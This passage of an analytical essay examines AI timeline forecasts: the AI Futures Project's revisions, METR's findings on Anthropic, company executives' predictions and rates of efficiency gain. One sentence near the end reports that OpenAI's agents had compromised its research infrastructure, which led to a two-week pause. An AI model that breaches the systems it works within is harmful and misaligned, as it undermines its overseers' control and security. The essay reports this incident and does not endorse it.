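| Less speed-up from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years |
| New parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
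| Limits on compute for experiments | 1 year |

Little of the delay in the forecast came from new evidence; slower-than-expected growth in 80% time horizons added only about seven months. The older model had largely ignored diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research productivity would have permanently doubled the pace of efficiency gains.

The range of possible dates was also wide. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland gave a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, with a 10% chance of it arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2085.

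In January 2026 the magazine Inc. reported in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that this and other press reports contained substantial errors. Several mistook the default forecast on the project's website, which used Lifland's parameters, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI at the time was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035, so 2034 looks more like Lifland's forecast. Reporters also compared the most likely year from *AI 2027* with a new median, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had moved by two to three years since April 2025.

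### What moved the dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again, this time because the inputs had changed. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newer models and METR's revised tasks led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

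Kokotajlo's lower threshold requires about one and a half fewer doublings. On a simple exponential, that brings the forecast date forward by about a year and a half if each doubling takes a year, but only about six months if each takes four months. Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 doublings short of the old threshold, so the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months. The doubling time therefore probably mattered more than the threshold in this revision, although Kokotajlo's full model does not assume a simple exponential.

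By August the forecasters doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore adds two other ways to set the threshold. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

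Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, which must rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028. The threshold matters less here than with time horizons, because raising it to 32, the full model's central value, adds less than four months. But current uplift is hard to measure, and Kokotajlo's estimate drew partly on Anthropic's surveys of its staff. These changes to the method made the group more confident but moved its dates only slightly.

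The METR report on Anthropic then shifted the group's forecasts a lot. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from around 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters in the group now consider 2027 likely for a SAR, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

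They tried several methods before settling on those figures:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | 2027 |
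| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods that produced these similar dates are far from independent. Several use Anthropic's own data, and the last uses METR's estimate directly. Davidson's model also assumes that a software intelligence explosion happens. The AI Futures Model gave later dates when Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI's contribution had also been 1.2-fold in May.

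METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that, AI's contribution in November would be a little over 1.2-fold, about what the forecasters assumed for May. Their starting point would then be roughly six months too far ahead. Naam gives another reason for doubt, which is that the tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly than *AI 2027* projected.

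Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of an intelligence explosion complains that the METR report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is much more worried, also wants far more concrete evidence. Zvi thinks the update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Zvi would be surprised, though, if nothing close to one appeared by the end of 2028, unless somebody acts to slow development.

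### Forecasts from outside the project

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from earlier in 2026, gives just under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, up from a previous estimate of about 15%. The estimate rose largely because models had become much better at very large software projects whose results are easy to check.

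Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind even more. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He thinks AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

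Patel's argument relies on METR's findings and the comparison between AI research and mathematics in the previous section, and doesn't require a threshold in effective compute. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody understands why they work. Patel argues that researchers leave useful combinations of known ideas untried, citing AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

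Somebody still has to decide which combinations deserve an expensive test, though. Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also cites spending on AI agents by the OpenAI researchers who use them most, which rose over the summer from about $1,000 a day each to more than $7,000. That spending shows how much they use the agents, but not how much faster the research goes.

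The AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave much later dates. According to the AI Futures Project, their median was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable. Their answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in which year it would reach a given likelihood.

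The academics answered about three years before the METR report, and before AI had solved any Millennium Prize problem. More recent forecasts have also been too slow. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier questions) had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd had underestimated it too. These errors are a good reason to expect AI to reach both milestones before the survey's median dates, but a poor guide to how much earlier, because an error over 18 months may not grow in proportion over 20 years.

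### How much of the spread comes from definitions

A SAR needs to excel only at AI research, so it should arrive before AI that excels at everything, but forecasts differ on how long before. In Lifland's January 2026 medians, two or three years separate an Automated Coder from TED-AI. The November forecasts give TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, so it could follow a SAR within months. Forecast dates can therefore differ by a few years because they refer to different milestones.

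The gap of about 20 years between the AI Futures Project's dates and the academics' 2047 is harder to explain. TED-AI must equal top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while the survey's machines must outperform people at every possible task. The survey's standard is stricter, so machines should meet it later, but the academics also answered three years earlier, with much less evidence of rapid progress. The wording of the question can also matter a lot. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the same academics expected the full automation of jobs to become possible 69 years later.

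A forecast's date also depends on whether it defines the milestone by what AI can do or by how widely people use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. But he gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming capable of it. The same view of the technology could therefore lead him to give dates about a decade apart, depending on the definition.

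Forecasts also depend on political assumptions. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who shares the project's other views but expects governments or companies to deliberately slow development should expect later dates.

Forecasters who agree on the milestone and use the same forecasting model can still arrive at very different dates. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model to forecast TED-AI, and their medians were four years apart.

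## Company statements about superintelligence compared with the trends

AI companies have published their own dates, and their executives can see models and research results that outside forecasters can't. Very few of these dates are for superintelligence. Most are for earlier milestones, such as AGI or an automated researcher, which each company defines in its own way.

| Speaker | Date of claim | Milestone | Predicted date | Stated basis | Outcome by December 2026 |
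|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | About 2010 | AGI | About 2030 | Growth in compute and algorithms | Open |
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025 or early 2026 | No published calculation | Missed |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", at Nobel level in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Current pace of research | Partly met |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Progress of internal tools | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
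| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Progress of internal tools | Open |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | AI that makes "more significant discoveries" | 2028 | Growing length of tasks AI can do | Met early, in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI that builds its next generation autonomously | 2027 or January 2028 | Smooth growth in capability, plus feedback | Not yet |
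| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | June 2026 | AGI | 2029 to 2031 | Legg's extrapolation | Open |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | November 2026 | An "avalanche" of pre-training advances | As soon as 2027 | Analogy with mathematics | Open |

Company predictions have been both too aggressive and too cautious. Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. No measured trend supported that date, since the best models could then manage software tasks of only a few minutes. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) predicted only very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but the company's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem ten months after it was published.

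Meta is missing from the table because Mark Zuckerberg gave no date when he wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight".

### OpenAI's research intern

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that Altman set both of OpenAI's research targets in October 2025. He called them internal goals and said the company might fail to reach them. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target, an AI research intern. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

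OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, and many run several at once. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June their total running time was less than the researchers' working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. Several teams that used to help colleagues fix broken experiments reported fewer visitors, and one stopped holding help sessions.

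Most of these figures measure how much people use the agents. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An eight-hour run adds the same amount to the total whether the agent succeeds or fails. OpenAI expects overall research progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

Task results are better evidence. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The announcement's text gives no such figure for tasks that take a few days, the length used in the definition. Naam interprets the company's later records as showing that its models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

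Whether OpenAI met its target also depends on which description of an intern we use. Particle News reported before the deadline that OpenAI envisaged agents working for hours or days with minimal human direction. The September definition requires human direction, so it is easier to meet. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. In July, the senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Brown knows the work well but is not neutral. OpenAI probably delivered something that fits its September definition, at least for shorter tasks.

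### An automated researcher by March 2028

Fortune (2026) describes the next target as a system that could set its own research questions. Task length gives a rough idea of how far the published trends would take OpenAI by March 2028. Suppose the intern can do three working days of research, or 24 hours. If task length doubled every 89 days, METR's fastest recent estimate, it would grow about 70-fold in the 18 months to that date, to roughly ten months of full-time work. With METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, it would reach only about four weeks.

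Even a system that could do ten months of well-defined work would not be an automated researcher in Fortune's sense, because somebody would still have to choose the questions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, and high-level planning was still a minimal share in August. In METR's November measurements, models were also weakest where success depends on judgement. Reaching the target therefore requires an improvement that no published trend measures. OpenAI says it is making strong progress but has not published evidence that would let outsiders check this.

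### Pachocki's avalanche

Pachocki's remark about 2027 comes from the essay in which OpenAI published its loss figures. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a new base model suddenly began to solve important ones. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in deep learning research, where people have often missed simple insights for years. He writes that "as soon as 2027 we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training.

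This claim requires progress to accelerate. Ho and colleagues measured a threefold efficiency gain per year, so an avalanche that packed three years of progress at that rate into one would make training 27 times as efficient. OpenAI's steeper loss curve in 2026 doesn't show that the avalanche has started, since Pachocki credits most of the improvement to long-term research and investment in compute.

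The analogy is plausible but limited. Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but he does not estimate how much that would slow an avalanche. He also doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will move fast enough to allow the full acceleration. His statement is best read as a warning about what could become possible, since "conceivably" implies that it may well not happen.

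### Anthropic's moving milestone

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it could arrive "as early as 2026". *The road to artificial general intelligence* (MIT Technology Review Insights, 2025) summarises his definition of powerful AI as a system that has Nobel-level ability, can switch between text, audio and the physical world, and pursues goals by itself.

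Models now meet parts of that definition. Solving a Millennium Prize problem is Nobel-level work in mathematics, and agents regularly work for hours without help. But models don't yet perform at that level in most fields, and they remain unreliable at judging which work is worth doing. People with looser definitions would already count the forecast as correct. A September post on Noahpinion says that AGI or artificial superintelligence, "or whatever you want to call it, is certainly here", although the world remains much the same.

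Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI was perhaps two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Taken literally, that is about a year later than the date Anthropic gave the government. He also made a more testable claim in the essay, quoted by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation autonomously builds the next.

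By September he thought this loop of recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). On 30 November he wrote that current AI cannot build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is consistent with the January forecast, which covers January 2027 to January 2028.

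The forecast is based partly on how quickly models have improved at coding. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. But a model could write all of that code and still depend on people to choose experiments and interpret the results. METR found in the autumn that AI was still mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers. Amodei's date can therefore be right only if AI's role changes quickly, and outsiders can't check how close that change is because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

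The date also depends on what Anthropic and lawmakers decide. Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It bars each new frontier model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's three latest internal models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. At that pace, the longer wait would constrain Anthropic, because a model's successor would often finish training before the wait ended.

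### Google DeepMind's steady date

Google DeepMind's leaders have changed their predicted date for AGI much less. In an interview transcript on Versolexis, Hassabis recalls that when he and Legg started DeepMind in 2010, they extrapolated compute and algorithmic progress and predicted that AGI would take about 20 years. "I think we're pretty much on track," he says.

In spring 2025 Hassabis expected early AGI in five to ten years, and a Google DeepMind safety paper gave 2030 as a possible but very uncertain date for powerful AI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*. By June 2026 his estimate was "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year", according to *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* in the newsletter fasterplease. At an event that month he predicted that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity",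 according to a transcript from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

This date follows more directly from an efficiency trend than any other in the table. It was chosen before modern language models existed and still looks reasonable, perhaps a little late. That is impressive, but some of the success may be luck, because nobody in 2010 could have calculated how much compute AGI would need.

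Hassabis also thinks AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as memory and learning after deployment. This is compatible with a date based on smooth trends. The past trend in algorithmic progress includes the transformer, so anyone who extends it already assumes that more breakthroughs will come at about the same rate. But if just one of them took a few years longer to find, the predicted date would be too early.

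### The efficiency rates companies cite

Companies' figures for efficiency gains run from 4× to 40× a year, mainly because they describe different resources.

| Source | What becomes cheaper | Company's annual rate | Independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | Training a model of given ability | About 4× | 3× to 6×, with Epoch AI's Ho guessing 10× |
| Altman, February 2025 | Using a model of given ability | About 10× | 5× to 50× |
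| OpenAI, November 2025 | Using a model of given ability | About 40× | 5× to 50× |

Amodei guessed 4× a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He compared this with an earlier estimate of 1.68× a year, which is the 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown found for image models, and noted that the earlier estimate left out hardware. If his 4× includes better chips, which have improved about 1.5-fold a year, then methods account for only about 2.7×, which is close to the rates from statistical fits. This lower rate would also weaken Byrnes's objection that 4× a year implies an unbelievable 16,000-fold gain over seven years, since the gain would be about 1,000-fold.

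In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, he said the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is roughly 43-fold a year and much faster than his general rate. But according to OpenAI's list prices, GPT-4o launched at about a fifth of GPT-4's price. The 150-fold drop fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released two months later.

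Altman's general rule is more defensible than his example. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5× to 10× a year, and Emberson and Roodman's estimate averages 13×, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI*. The 40× in *AI progress and recommendations* equals the rate Epoch AI found for matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions. That rate was measured for one level of ability on one test and is too high as a general rate.

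The price figures are weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive, because they measure catch-up progress. Amodei's training figure is more relevant because a laboratory can spend the saving on a better model.

Google cofounder Sergey Brin guessed in an interview (Kantrowitz 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*) that algorithmic advances will matter more than extra compute, as they have in simulations of gravity. The available estimates do not settle this. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute contributes about 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve tenfold, as Ho guesses, they contribute about 59% instead.

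### A billion-dollar task for $1,000

Google DeepMind scientist Tim Genewein made the most explicit extrapolation in an essay of 19 November 2026. He predicts "cognitive industrialization", in which intellectual work becomes a cheap, standardised commodity. If trends continue, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. That is a millionfold fall, which means the cost would drop by a factor of almost exactly four each year.

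Reports of the essay differ on what went into this figure. IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一* gives annual gains of 1.5× for hardware and 3× for algorithms, while the Russian article *Что будет после AGI* gives 3× to 6× for training algorithms. Multiplying that 3× to 6× range by the 1.5× hardware gain gives 4.5× to 9× a year, which is faster than 4×.

*From AGI to ASI*, the technical report behind *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), explains that the range of 3× to 6× describes training, while the $1,000 figure is for running a fixed amount of AI work. For the latter, the researchers assume a 3× annual gain from algorithms. They round the resulting 4.5× down to "at least 4×" to be cautious.

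These roundings matter a great deal over ten years:

| Annual fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Cost of the $1 billion task after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | Rounded rate in the technical report | $954 |
| 4.5× | Hardware 1.5×, running models 3× | $294 |
| 9× | Hardware 1.5×, fastest training rate 6× | 29 cents |
| 13× | Average measured fall in prices | Less than 1 cent |

The 4× and 4.5× rows are the most sensible of the four. They are also close to the fall of about 4.6× a year in the price of open models, but this is not independent confirmation because Genewein and colleagues took their 3× from the same study. The 9× row isn't a reasonable forecast for this task because it mixes running costs with training gains. The 13× row extends a price trend that has lasted only a few years and includes falling profit margins, which can't fall forever.

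Ten years is a long time to extrapolate any of these rates. If the 4× trend held for five years and then stopped, the task would still cost almost $1 million. The researchers argue that much intellectual work would become cheap even if their estimates were wrong by some orders of magnitude. That seems right for work that current models already do well.

Their treatment of investment is weaker. They calculate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year by multiplying 1.5× for hardware, 3× for algorithms and 2.5× for spending on chips, then rounding down. For readers who doubt that spending can keep growing, they remove the 2.5× and keep the other two rates. But developers find better methods partly by running more experiments, and they make many cheap models by distilling larger, more expensive ones. If investment stopped growing, algorithmic gains would probably slow too.

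The calculation also gives no date for superintelligence, which the report describes as AI more capable than large organisations of people. The researchers say they don't know how effective compute translates into new abilities. If each step in ability needs exponentially more compute, progress could be slow even if effective compute grows tenfold a year. More advanced AI might also need far more computing to run, which would make the price of today's tasks a poor guide to future prices.

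### Money, liability and inside knowledge

AI companies need a lot of capital, and predicting that superintelligence will arrive soon helps them raise it, because high valuations are much easier to justify if AI will soon do most intellectual work. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Infobae cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and hopes for a valuation of $2 trillion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion in a single round.

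Public statements help with hiring too. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Zvi worries that candidates cite such practices to seem a good fit. The same pressure could affect what applicants say about timelines, although neither makes that point.

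Some critics suspect that companies warn about superintelligence to influence regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the video startup Argil, argues that regulating frontier laboratories would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out competitors. A company that wants such regulation soon has a reason to say the danger is near.

US securities law gives companies some reason to be careful, because it makes them liable for misleading investors about important facts. It protects forecasts that come with suitable warnings, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic in particular has good reason to avoid firm dates. This may be one reason executives so often say "could" and "maybe", though people who were simply uncertain would use the same words. A company that privately expected a sudden acceleration and told investors nothing could also be misleading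 them.

The companies have also accepted delays that are hard to explain as marketing. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. These decisions suggest that executives believe at least part of what they say about the pace of progress, but they are much weaker evidence that superintelligence will arrive in any particular year.

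Company staff also know more than outsiders about unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which supports the staff on one important point. But staff can still estimate badly, as they did in the polls that reported twelvefold productivity.

Staff may also expect rapid progress for reasons unrelated to what they have seen. People who already expect it are more likely to join an AI company, and many employees own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. Researchers could test whether inside knowledge makes staff more accurate or only more confident by asking staff at several companies for forecasts that come due within a year and comparing these with forecasts from outsiders who follow AI closely.
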